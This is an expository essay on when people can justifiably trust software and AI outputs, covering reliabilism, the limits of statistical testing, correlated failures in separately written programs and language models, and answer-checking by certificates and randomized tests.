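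Expert knowledge, the fourth source, is weak on its own because experts' judgments are partly idiosyncratic. It matters more in climate science, where there is too little data to validate some simulations properly. Experts choose a model's assumptions and also decide which results are believable. An expert who accepts any result in the range she expects will catch wild errors but miss any that fall within that range.

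Durán and Formanek offer no way to measure how much each source contributes, and a program can do very well on one source and still deserve no trust. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. It scored 0.954 on a measure of how well it ranked criminals above non-criminals, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. When they shuffled the labels and retrained it, its accuracy fell to 48 percent, which suggests that it had not simply memorized the photographs.

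Durán argues that no one should believe a person is a criminal based on this network's output, because nothing in the network connects facial features with any accepted account of crime. That should matter even to a strict reliabilist, who cares only whether the network is usually right, because the score only shows how the network did on one collection of photographs. Without a theory of why faces should reveal criminality, there is little reason to expect the same success on photographs from elsewhere.

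### Which process is reliable?

The Wu and Zhang network might be very accurate on its own photographs and useless on the street, so its reliability depends on what people use it for. Philosophers call this the generality problem. Any belief results from a process that fits many descriptions, and the error rate can vary greatly depending on which description we choose.

Suppose a face-recognition program wrongly matches photographs of two different people once in every 100,000 comparisons. At a border gate, it compares each traveller's face with the photograph in her passport. If 1,000 people try the gate with someone else's passport, the expected number who get through is 1,000 × 1/100,000 = 0.01. When an officer believes that a traveller who passed is who she says she is, he will almost always be right.

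Now suppose the police use the same program to compare a picture from a crime scene with a database of a million faces. The expected number of false matches is

1,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 10.

If the culprit is in the database and the program finds him, he will be one of about eleven matches. A detective who picks one of them and believes he is the culprit, with no other evidence, will be right about 9 percent of the time. If the culprit is not in the database, every match is wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance of no false matches is about e⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 22,000, so the program will nearly always return at least one match.

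The program's error rate per comparison is the same at the gate and in the police station, but people form different beliefs in the two places and form them in different ways. Schmidt and Blatt conclude that the process to be rated must include the user. If a robot's screen displays "door, 100%", a novice may conclude that there is certainly a door ahead, while someone who knows the system's limitations will be more cautious. The radiation map for the KIARA robot is designed to show radiation from solid objects, so an officer who does not know this might take a clear map to mean that a contaminated laboratory is safe. The same output can therefore be part of a reliable process for one person and an unreliable one for another. A detective who treats all eleven matches as leads and finds out where each person was on the night of the crime is using a much better process than one who makes an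 arrest straight away.

The right level of detail for the description is not obvious. "Consulting a computer" is too broad to have a useful error rate, while "searching for this face in this database at 3:15 on Tuesday" is too narrow, because it happened only once and was either right or wrong. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, quotes the philosopher Stefan Buijsman, who argues that one needs a method for fixing the range of cases over which to measure reliability. A reasonable rule is to include every feature known to affect the error rate, such as the size of the database, the lighting and whether people are wearing masks, as long as someone has tested the program under those conditions. This rules out quoting the error rate from the border gate in a criminal trial, but it does not fully solve the problem, since people may not know which features matter.

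### Rare but serious errors

Paul Humphreys, whose definition of opacity Durán and Formanek adopted, argued in 2020 that reliabilism is the wrong theory for neural networks because of what he called statistically insignificant but serious errors. A program may be right so often that one more error barely changes its success rate, yet that error may be bad enough that people should no longer regard the program as a source of knowledge. Durán imagines a program that has always identified the right suspects and then places an innocent person at the scene of a crime.

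Durán also discusses the Ariane 5 rocket, which was destroyed about 37 seconds into its first flight in 1996. The guidance software tried to store a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity as a 16-bit integer, but the number was larger than the maximum of 32,767. Engineers had reused the code from Ariane 4, where it had worked, without properly checking it against the new rocket's flight path. Durán treats this as a rare error in a system with a good record. But the error would not have been rare on Ariane 5, because the same code would have failed on every similar flight. The good record came from a different process, guiding Ariane 4, so this case is an instance of the generality problem.

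Other cases are harder to answer, and Durán has a different reply for each kind. If an error might be a random fault, he says, people should run the program again under the same conditions. If the error does not recur, it was probably bad luck, and they can keep treating the program as reliable. This works for a passing hardware fault, but a face search with a systematic flaw will return the same wrong man every time. It also doesn't work for events that can't be repeated, such as a rocket launch.

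If conditions have changed, as when people began wearing masks during the COVID-19 pandemic, Durán recommends suspending trust in a face-recognition program until the old conditions return or someone adapts the program. He thinks people who trusted a program on the wrong grounds should give up those grounds once better ones are available. For example, anyone who relied on Wu and Zhang's facial measurements should turn to social and psychological theories of crime.

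Sometimes a program errs because of a factor nobody has thought of. NarxCare, a system that scores patients' risk of misusing prescription drugs, wrongly flagged a woman because her pets' prescriptions were in her name. For such cases, Durán wants doctors, scientists and others to debate a program's outputs and, if necessary, overrule earlier judgements of its reliability. Checking every output would defeat the purpose of the program, so he reserves this scrutiny for critical cases.

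This is mostly good advice for people who have already discovered a serious error. It is less helpful to someone deciding whether to rely on a program in the first place, who needs to distinguish between believing an output and acting on it. Suppose a correct output brings a benefit b, an error costs L, and the probability of error is e. If doing without the program brings neither gain nor loss, using it is worthwhile on average only if

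(1 − e)b > eL, which means e < b/(b + L).

If an error does 9,999 times as much harm as a correct output does good, the error rate must be below 1 in 10,000 for the program to do more good than harm on average. A program that is right 99.9 percent of the time is then not good enough to use, even though each of its outputs is very probably true. So the seriousness of an error can be a decisive reason not to act on an output, but it doesn't make the program less accurate.

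On Schmidt and Blatt's account, a process needs a higher rate of true beliefs to count as reliable when mistakes would do more harm. They use a well-known example in which a driver sees long queues at the bank on Friday and goes home, remembering that it is usually open on Saturdays. Many people would say that he knows it will be open if he only risks a small fine, but not if a late deposit would be disastrous. Philosophers dispute whether the stakes affect what he knows, but either way he should check the opening hours in the second case.

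Humphreys's point is stronger when a strange error reveals how a program works. One well-known image classifier labeled a husky a wolf because there was snow in the background. This counts as only one error in the statistics, but it suggests that the classifier had been right about many other pictures because people tend to photograph wolves in snow. If so, those successes are poor evidence of how it would do with pictures from a zoo in summer. One such error can justify a large loss of confidence. A reliabilist can accept this, since she cares about the program's tendency to be right and not just its score so far.

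### Whether anyone can answer for the result

Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, argues that reliability is not enough when scientists work together. She uses "trust" to mean more than justified reliance on an output, and reserves it for those who can take responsibility for what they do. A rope that snaps can disappoint a climber but cannot betray her, because it is not a person. Scientists need this kind of trust because they cannot check all of their colleagues' work. Koskinen quotes Hardwig (1991), who called the trustworthiness of a community's members "the ultimate foundation for much of our knowledge".

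A biologist who does not understand her microscope can trust the people who designed it, because they understand it and can answer for it. Koskinen argues that opaque AI tools undermine this kind of trust. The developers of an image classifier do not fully understand how it reaches its results, so no one can take full and informed responsibility for them. As an example of what can go wrong, she describes how Tom Brown and colleagues printed a small, brightly coloured patch that led image classifiers to label almost any scene containing it as a toaster. A scientist will probably notice if a classifier labels a seagull as a toaster, but she may well miss a subtler mistake.

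Koskinen accepts that Durán and Formanek describe well how scientists use such tools, but objects that they leave out responsibility. She also considers treating a scientist and her software as a single agent, with the scientist answering for both. One version requires the scientist to be able to tell when something has gone wrong, which she often can't do with an opaque classifier.

One reply is that people can answer for a tool without understanding every output. They can answer for testing it properly, reporting its error rate honestly, and restricting it to the conditions they tested. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it worked, and they were still responsible for choosing the dose and the patient. Schmidt and Blatt want independent certifiers to play a similar role for computer systems, with access to a record of the main design choices and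 known problems. Users could then trust a certifier's promise that errors are rare, but this promise is narrower than the one the microscope's designers could make, because it doesn't guarantee that a particular match is correct.

Koskinen's objection also doesn't apply to every opaque tool. Scientists don't fully know how their own minds come up with ideas, but she considers this acceptable because they must justify their claims publicly and independently of the thinking that led to them. For the same reason, she accepts using opaque software to suggest hypotheses that scientists then justify by other means. Her objection doesn't apply to the Fermat proof, because anyone can run a checker on its steps, however Claude came up with them. A face-recognition program gives the detective a name but no argument that anyone could check, so he has to find independent evidence or rely on the program's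 error rate.

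## How far testing and past success can carry trust

A detective who relies on a face-recognition program's error rate needs a source for that figure. Reliabilists hold that a reliable process can justify a belief, but nobody can observe reliability directly. People observe that a program has given right answers so far, and they have to judge how strongly that record supports the conclusion that it is reliable.

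### What a clean record supports

Suppose each run of a program fails with probability p, and the runs are independent, meaning that the outcome of one doesn't affect the others. The probability that n runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 1 in 100, a tester would see 300 successes in a row only about 5 percent of the time, so 300 successes are fairly strong evidence that p is below 1 in 100.

The general rule comes from finding the value of p at which a clean record has a probability of exactly 5 percent:

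(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 3,000 runs without a failure, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 1 in 1,000. A single failure in those 3,000 runs would raise the bound to about 1 in 630.

The 95 percent means that a tester who applied the rule to many programs would set the bound too low at most 5 percent of the time. To say how probable it is that this particular program fails less than once in 1,000 runs, she also needs a *prior*, meaning how likely she considered each failure rate before the test. If she considered every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely, the probability after n successes that the failure rate p is below x is 1 − (1 − x)ⁿ⁺¹, which gives almost the same bound.

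Other priors give very different results. Suppose she thinks the program has an even chance of having no faults, and that a faulty version would fail once in 1,000 runs. A faulty version would survive 3,000 runs only 5 percent of the time, so after a clean test she should be 95 percent sure that there are no faults. But if she thinks a faulty version would fail only once in a million runs, the same test should raise her confidence from 50 percent to just 50.1 percent.

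For programs that run continuously, counting hours is more natural than counting runs. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider an observer who starts with no useful beliefs about the failure rate. After t₀ hours without a failure, this observer should give the program a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) of running another t hours without one. A program that has run 1,000 hours without a failure therefore has a 50 percent chance of running 1,000 more, but only a 9 percent chance of running 10,000 more.

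An observer who starts out more confident can expect longer failure-free operation, but that expectation then rests mostly on the initial confidence. In the simplest version of the formula, a favourable prior counts as b extra hours of clean running, so after t₀ failure-free hours of testing, the probability of another t hours without failure is (b + t₀)/(b + t₀ + t). To reach even odds of a million failure-free hours after a test of only 1,000, b has to be 999,000, which means the observer already thought the odds were almost even before the test.

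### A billion hours

Regulators want some systems to fail far less often than this. A common requirement for critical systems in airliners is no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini don't think this is excessive, because in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, a system failing at that rate would still have about a 10 percent chance of at least one catastrophic failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

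A system that averages one failure per billion hours only just meets the requirement. A tester running one copy of it should expect to wait about 114,000 years for the first failure. By the rule of three, 95 percent confidence that a system meets the requirement takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, work through a stricter requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. Under that requirement, the expected wait for one failure is 114 years even with 10,000 copies running at once.

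Fixing bugs as they appear doesn't avoid the problem. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli analyzed, a program's failure rate fell from 98 percent of inputs to less than 0.1 percent as programmers removed bugs. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to make the program reliable enough for the ten-hour flight, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini found a similar slowdown in a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less.

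These limits vary between systems. An emergency shutdown system for a nuclear reactor acts only when something goes wrong, so engineers can simulate emergencies much faster than real ones occur. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) mention a proposed British reactor whose protection system had to fail no more than once in a billion emergencies. If each simulation took a tenth of a second, 1,000 computers could run the necessary three billion in three and a half days. They accept that cheap computing has made very large tests possible, but warn that other doubts then matter more. Either the simulator or the *test oracle*, the procedure that decides whether each answer is correct, may be wrong.

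A feasible test often adds little, so engineers might look for a strong prior in the record of the methods they used to build the program. Littlewood and Strigini show that this record is usually too short. If engineers start with no opinion about a method, and it has produced a sufficiently reliable system in all n attempts, the probability that it will succeed next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten attempts, there is a 1 in 12 chance that the eleventh system will not be reliable enough.

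### Whether future inputs resemble past ones

All of these figures hold only if the program keeps receiving the same kinds of inputs, in roughly the same proportions, as it did during the test. Suppose a tax program gets every return right except those of people paid in two currencies, who make up 1 in 10,000 of its users. A random sample of 3,000 returns has a 74 percent chance of including none of theirs. A tester who sees no failures in that sample concludes, correctly, that the program fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 returns. But if the tax authority installs the program in a border town where half of the residents are paid in two currencies, the program will get half of the returns wrong.

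A bridge that holds 40 tonnes will also hold 39, but a program can handle 39 and 41 correctly and fail at 40. Littlewood and Strigini note that operating systems are much more reliable at some sites than at others, and that nobody knows how to convert a failure rate measured at one site into a rate for another. A similar change of conditions preceded the failure of the first Ariane 5, which reused software from Ariane 4 on a different flight path.

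A clean record is good evidence when people can predict a program's inputs and the record covers a representative sample of them. A spelling checker that has handled a newspaper's articles for a year will probably handle next week's. A clean record is much weaker evidence of how a program will behave when it is first used in a new country or in an unprecedented emergency.

### Agreement between separately written programs

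Someone who cannot test a program for long enough could compare its output with that of a second program. In *N-version programming*, separate teams each write a version of a program from the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions and takes a majority vote on their outputs. In the Airbus A310, the system controlling the wing flaps compared the outputs of two different programs and disconnected itself if they disagreed for too long.

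How much agreement is worth depends on whether the programs fail on the same inputs. Suppose each of three programs fails on 1 input in 1,000. If their failures are independent, the probability that at least two fail together is

3p² − 2p³ ≈ 3 in a million.

Now suppose that 1 input in 100 is hard. Each program fails on a tenth of the hard inputs and never on the others, so its overall failure rate is still 1 in 1,000. The probability that the majority fails is

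0.01 × (3 × 0.1² − 2 × 0.1³) = 280 in a million.

| Failures per million inputs | Independent failures | Failures only on hard inputs |
|---|---|---|
| One program | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Two particular programs at once | 1 | 100 |
| Majority of three | 3 | 280 |

When some inputs are hard, voting still reduces failures by a factor of nearly four, but an engineer who assumed independence would overestimate the system's reliability about ninetyfold. This can happen even if the programmers don't copy each other, as long as they find the same things difficult.

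Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether real programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities, in Virginia and California, each wrote a program for an imaginary missile-defence system. The program had to examine simulated radar echoes, check 15 conditions (such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given size) and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work, and Knight and Leveson accepted each program only after it passed 200 random test cases.

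They then ran every program on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a separately written program that had already been through several million tests. Six of the students' programs never failed, and all but four were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, and eight failed together on two of those. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates from the programs' individual failure rates that there would have been about 127 such cases if the programs had failed independently. The excess is about 100 standard deviations, so chance cannot explain it.

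Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact mathematics but not when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one student forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Every shared fault that Knight and Leveson had found by then appeared in programs from both universities, so the students probably didn't get them from classmates.

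Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the experiment was small, the testing inadequate and the programming process "casual". They thought a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults, and pointed to their own study of six programs, in which identical faults were rare. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the UCLA study had counted faults, not simultaneous failures, and had not tested for independence. Different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They added that a NASA-led group had tested 20 programs, written by a method similar to UCLA's, and also rejected independence.

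Another critic argued that a voting system gives a wrong answer only if most of its programs make the same mistake. If they make different mistakes, they disagree and nobody is misled. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no answer when one is needed has still failed. That is right for an aircraft in flight, but someone deciding whether to believe an output is better off with a warning than with a wrong answer. The distinction seems to have mattered little in this experiment, because a recount with a separate vote on each of the 241 parts of the output gave the same results.

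The critics had a stronger case if they meant only that voting is useful. In Knight and Leveson's own data, a single program failed on average in 700 cases per million, and a group of three failed in about 40. If the programs had failed independently, the group would have failed in about 1. Knight and Leveson claimed only that engineers should not calculate a system's reliability by assuming independence, not that voting was useless.

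Engineers also cannot easily measure how far a particular system's programs depart from failing independently. Butler and Finelli imagine three programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours but fail together once in ten million hours. A test lasting 100 years would probably show no joint failures, and engineers who then assumed independence would estimate the system to be hundreds of times more reliable than it is. To rule out rare joint failures, they would have to test the whole system for as long as if it were a single program.

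Programs from different companies can also disagree much more than their users expect. In the early 1990s, Hatton and Roberts studied about 15 large packages for processing seismic data, which geologists use to map underground rock (*How accurate is scientific software?*, 1994). They gave nine of the packages the same data and settings. According to Never Work in Theory's *How Reliable is Scientific Software?* (2021), the average difference between the results grew by about 1 percent for every 4,000 lines of code, which would be about 10 percent after 40,000 lines. The differences were not random, so averaging the results would not necessarily remove the errors. A geologist who had used only one package would have had no sign of the problem. When a question has one right answer, disagreement between two programs shows that at least one of them is wrong. Agreement is less informative because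 the programs may share a mistake.

### Agreement between language models

Language models have made it easy to write many versions of a program. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI coding agents, which are language models equipped to write and run code. They tried 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200-case test, and 27 of these made no mistakes in a million cases. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have been expected to fail together in 115 cases, but this happened in 429.

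Most of the faulty programs made the same geometrical mistake. The specification required the smallest circle enclosing three points, but they calculated the circle through all three. For the points (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 0.1), the smallest enclosing circle has a radius of 1, but the circle through all three has a radius of about 5. Using different programming languages didn't prevent this. Among pairs of faulty programs in different languages, more than half failed on exactly the same inputs.

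Voting reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million. But one program failed 10,469 times, while the other 47 averaged about 173, so much of the improvement came from outvoting that one program. Voting was good at removing a mistake only when few programs made it.

The same pattern appears when models answer questions directly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with the 33 percent expected from random choice. Some of this agreement is expected because one wrong option is often more plausible than the others. But more accurate models tended to have more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Agreement between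 the two best models is therefore weaker evidence that an answer is right than a user might think.

### Reliable without proof

Software fails much less often than one might expect if testing can support only modest claims and separate programs share mistakes. In his 1996 paper *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?*, the computer scientist Tony Hoare examines why. He recalls that twenty years earlier it had been reasonable to predict that errors would limit the size of programs, because professional programmers left between one and ten errors in every thousand lines, and any of them could in principle ruin the whole system. Yet by 1996 telephone exchanges were running on tens of millions of lines. A study had linked several thousand deaths to dependence on computers, but only about ten of them were due to software errors.

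Hoare's explanation was mostly ordinary engineering. Managers made programmers defend their designs to colleagues before going further. Testers looked for weaknesses in the way a team worked as well as in its code. Programmers also built in extra protection, such as routines that searched a telephone exchange's records for implausible entries and reset them. These routines lengthened the average time between crashes from hours to months. Losing an occasional call was acceptable, though Hoare noted that the same technique would be a bad idea in air traffic control. He also credited research on proof, which had improved programming languages even though few people proved their programs correct.

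Correcting the errors that people notice works well for software, and Hoare suggested a reason. He guessed that errors come in two kinds, those that cause trouble almost at once and those that hardly ever do. Most people use a program in a few standard ways, so early users run into the first kind and programmers remove them. A typical error found after that might not recur for 5,000 years. If users find 100 of these a year, the program may contain about half a million, and correcting every one that appears would take 1,000 years to reduce the error rate by 20 percent.

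Hoare offered this as a conjecture, but Littlewood and Strigini cite data that fit it: in some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. If he is right, mature software is reliable because its users keep doing what earlier users did, not because it has few errors. This gives an ordinary user good grounds for trusting a popular spreadsheet to add up a column. Those grounds are much weaker when an attacker is looking for inputs that ordinary users never try. Such weaknesses can go unnoticed through long use even in software built to catch mistakes, and in 2026 two proof checkers accepted bad proofs.

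*Software quality* (2018), a post on John D. Cook's blog, asks Hoare's question again twenty years later, when systems had grown far larger. Surfing Complexity's *How did software get so reliable without proof?* (2020) argues that Hoare asked the wrong question, because it was the systems that include software that became reliable, and he overlooked the people who operate them. Operators notice strange readings, work around known bugs and step in when a program fails. If a hospital has used a dosing program safely for ten years while pharmacists caught its occasional absurd results, that record is evidence about the program and the pharmacists together, and a poor reason to let the program work without them.

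## Checking an answer without knowing how it was found

In 1903 the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is not prime by multiplying 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287. The product is 147,573,952,589,676,412,927, which equals 2⁶⁷ − 1. Someone trying the primes in order would have to try more than ten million of them before reaching the smaller factor. Checking Cole's answer takes one long multiplication, with 9 × 12 = 108 products of single digits, and it works however he found the factors.

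A program's error-free record supports trust in its next output only if the program keeps behaving as it has so far. Checking a factorization by multiplying the factors doesn't require this assumption, because it tests the answer rather than the program that produced it.

### Certificates

Most answers are harder to check than a pair of factors. Suppose a program reports that the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198 is 18. A user can easily see that 18 divides both numbers, but not that nothing larger does. If the program also returns the numbers 4 and −5, she can work out that

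4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18.

Because 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18, any number that divides both 252 and 198 also divides 18, so it cannot be larger than 18. The numbers 4 and −5 are a *certificate*, which is extra output that lets a simple procedure confirm an answer without repeating the work that found it.

In *Certifying Algorithms* (2010), McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues survey methods that produce a certificate with every answer. They know of more than 100 such methods. The user supplies an input x and gets back an answer y and a certificate w. A separate program, the checker, accepts or rejects the three together. The checker should be simple, and the user should be able to understand why w proves that y is right.

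For example, an organizer wants to divide her guests between two rooms so that no two enemies share a room. Mathematicians would treat this as colouring a graph, with a point for each guest, a line between each pair of enemies, and a colour for each room. If a valid colouring exists, it serves as the certificate, and the checker only has to confirm that each pair of enemies has different colours. If none exists, the program can return an *odd cycle*, such as five guests who each dislike the next, with the fifth disliking the first. If the first guest goes in room 1, the second must go in room 2, the third in room 1, the fourth in room 2, and the fifth in room 1, which puts the fifth with the first, an enemy.

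Every graph without a two-colouring contains an odd cycle. The programmer relies on this theorem to be sure that a certificate always exists, but the organizer doesn't need to know it. She only has to see that these five guests cannot be separated.

Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher turned to certificates because of a bug. In 1991 their program library, LEDA, began to include a test of whether a graph is planar, meaning it can be drawn without any lines crossing. Two years later, a researcher sent them a graph that the program had classified as non-planar, along with a drawing of it without crossings. They needed some days to find the mistake, which was in the code and not in the published algorithm.

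They then made the program justify a "no" answer by pointing out one of two patterns that cannot be drawn without crossings. One is the pattern in the old puzzle of connecting three houses to gas, water and electricity. In any crossing-free drawing of a connected graph, the number of points plus regions equals the number of lines plus two. The puzzle has 6 points and 9 lines, so a crossing-free drawing would have 5 regions. Each region would need at least 4 lines around it, and each line borders at most two regions, so 9 lines are enough for only 4 regions. LEDA's planarity program has about 900 lines of code, and its checkers have 130.

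A user with a sound checker doesn't have to trust the program or the people who wrote it. Even if a saboteur alters the program, the checker will reject any wrong answers. She can believe an answer because it passed the check, without relying on how the program found it or how accurate the program has been in the past. But if the checker rejects an answer, she is left without one, which may be a problem if she needs it immediately.

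### Checking with random numbers

Many programs return no certificate, but a user can sometimes check their answers anyway. Al-Khwarizmi described such a check for multiplication, later taught in schools as "casting out nines". To check that 37 × 48 = 1,776, a user adds up the digits of each number, repeating until only one digit is left. This gives 1 for 37, 3 for 48 and 3 for 1,776, and the answer passes because 1 × 3 = 3. The check misses any error that is a multiple of nine. Swapping two digits always produces such an error, so the check would also accept 1,767, and it would never catch a program whose only fault was swapping digits in its answers.

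Checks that use random choices don't have this kind of fixed blind spot. In 1977 Rusins Freivalds published one for matrix multiplication. A matrix is a table of numbers, and each entry in the product AB comes from multiplying a row of A by a column of B, term by term, and adding the results. Suppose a program claims that the product of two n × n matrices A and B is C. Freivalds's test has four steps:

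1. Make a column x of n entries by tossing a coin for each one, writing 0 for tails and 1 for heads.
2. Compute Bx, then multiply the result by A to get A(Bx).
3. Compute Cx.
4. If A(Bx) and Cx differ, reject C. If they are equal, toss the coins again and repeat.

For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (2, 0) and (1, 5). The correct product has rows (4, 10) and (10, 20), but the program returns (4, 10) and (10, 21). The four choices of x are equally likely.

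| x | A(Bx) | Cx | Does the test catch the error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | No |
| (1, 0) | (4, 10) | (4, 10) | No |
| (0, 1) | (10, 20) | (10, 21) | Yes |
| (1, 1) | (14, 30) | (14, 31) | Yes |

The test never rejects a correct product, and each round misses a wrong one with probability at most 1/2, whatever the size of the matrices. To see why, let D = AB − C. If C is wrong, D has a nonzero entry d, say in row i and column j. The test misses the error only if every entry of Dx is zero. Suppose every coin has been tossed except the one for entry j of x, and let s be the sum of the other terms in row i. Entry i of Dx will be s if the last coin gives 0 and s + d if it gives 1. These values are different, so at most one of them is zero, and the last coin has at least an even chance of exposing the error.

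The rounds are independent, so the probability that 20 rounds all miss a wrong product is at most

(1/2)²⁰ = 1/1,048,576,

which is less than one in a million.

Multiplying two n × n matrices in the ordinary way takes n³ multiplications of numbers. Each round of the test takes at most 3n², so 20 rounds take at most 60n². When n is 10,000, redoing the work takes a trillion multiplications and the test takes at most six billion, about 167 times fewer. Faster methods of multiplying matrices narrow the gap. For matrices smaller than 60 × 60, it would be quicker to redo the multiplication.

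Engineers who compare separately written programs cannot assume that the programs fail independently. The rounds of Freivalds's check are independent because the user tosses the coins. The bound on the chance of missing an error holds for every wrong product, even one that an opponent chose to be hard to detect, as long as the opponent chose it before seeing the coins.

The one-in-a-million figure is the chance that a wrong product passes, not the chance that a passing product is wrong. If the program is right only once in a million times, a product that passes 20 rounds could still be about as likely to be wrong as right. But the user can run another 20 rounds to cut the chance of missing an error to less than one in a trillion.

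### Checking a device for every input

Freivalds's test confirms one product, and the same program may get the next one wrong. This hardly matters if the user can check each product as it arrives. But if a device has to act before anyone could deal with a rejected answer, people want to know beforehand that its program will be right for every input. Testing can rarely show this.

A *sorting network* sorts a fixed number of values using a fixed series of comparisons. Each step compares the values in two given positions and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. For 16 values, Bose and Nelson found a network with 65 steps in 1962 and conjectured that it was the shortest possible. Others reduced this to 63 and then 62, and Green reached 60 in 1969.

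Hillis (1990), in *Co-evolving parasites improve simulated evolution as an optimization procedure*, used simulated evolution to search for sorting networks. He started with thousands of candidate networks and scored each one by how well it sorted sample inputs. In each generation he kept the better half and combined them, with occasional random changes, to make the next. The best network from his first runs had 65 steps. He then evolved small sets of test inputs as well, scoring each set by how many of its tests the network paired with it failed. This produced a network with 61 steps.

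Nobody designed this network as a whole. Hillis started every candidate with the same 32 steps, taken from the best networks people had already found. The other steps came from random variation and selection, so no one had a reason for putting each of them where it was.

Sixteen different values can arrive in about 21 trillion orders, but a sorting network can be checked without trying them all. *Optimal-Depth Sorting Networks* (2014) gives the classical *zero-one principle*: if a network correctly sorts every sequence of zeros and ones, it correctly sorts every sequence of any values. A 16-input network can therefore be checked with only 2¹⁶ = 65,536 sequences.

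To prove this, suppose a network sorts some input wrongly, so that a larger value b comes out ahead of a smaller value a. If we replace every value less than b with 0 and every other value with 1, no two values reverse their order, so each comparison can send the zeros and ones along the same paths as the original values. A 1 then comes out ahead of a 0. So any network that fails on some input also fails on a sequence of zeros and ones, and a network that passes all 65,536 tests sorts every input correctly.

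By the rule of three, 65,536 failure-free runs of an ordinary program on random inputs would support only the claim that it fails less than about once in 22,000 runs. The same number of tests proves much more about the network because people know that it only compares and swaps values. A program that could do other things could sort zeros and ones perfectly and scramble all other inputs. An engineer can therefore trust Hillis's network without knowing why its steps work, but she has to know that every step is a compare-and-swap.

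The method becomes impractical for larger networks. With 64 inputs there are 2⁶⁴ sequences of zeros and ones, which would take about 585 years to test at a billion per second.

### Short certificates and enormous ones

One counterexample is enough to refute a mathematical conjecture, just as one failure is enough to show that a network doesn't sort. The Jacobian conjecture, a problem in algebra, concerned maps that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another of the same length. A map's *Jacobian determinant* measures how the map stretches space near each point. Where it isn't zero, the map sends nearby points to different places. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map has a polynomial inverse, which would mean that no two points, however far apart, go to the same place.

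In July 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample found with the AI model Claude Fable. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* calls his announcement on social media "very casual". The map takes (x, y, z) to three numbers:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0), which anyone can check by hand. Checking that the determinant is −2 everywhere takes more algebra, but a computer can do it almost at once. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) dates its check in the proof assistant Isabelle to 20 July, the day of the announcement.

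The map was harder to find than to check. The mathematician Terence Tao explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog What's new, that 1,329 coefficients of the determinant all had to vanish, while a general polynomial of this size has only 120 coefficients to adjust. He thought a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find the map. Mathematicians later worked out a geometric explanation, but they didn't need one to accept that the conjecture was false.

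Proving that something does not exist can take a much longer certificate than proving that it does. The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem asks whether one can colour the whole numbers from 1 to n red and blue so that no three numbers a, b and c with a² + b² = c² all have the same colour. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) proved in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* that this is possible up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825. A computer can check a colouring of the first 7,824 numbers in about a second. Their proof that no colouring works for the first 7,825 is almost 200 terabytes long.

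They first translated the problem into logic. Each number i got a variable that is true if i is red and false if it is blue. For each triple, such as 3, 4 and 5, they required at least one of the three variables to be true and at least one to be false. They then split the problem into a million cases and gave these to a *SAT solver*, a program that looks for a way to satisfy a set of logical conditions all at once.

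When the solver found that a case was impossible, it wrote a proof. Most lines of the proof add a condition that follows from the earlier ones. To check such a line, the checker assumes that the new condition is false and follows the forced consequences until it reaches a contradiction. The checker must also confirm that the million cases cover every possibility.

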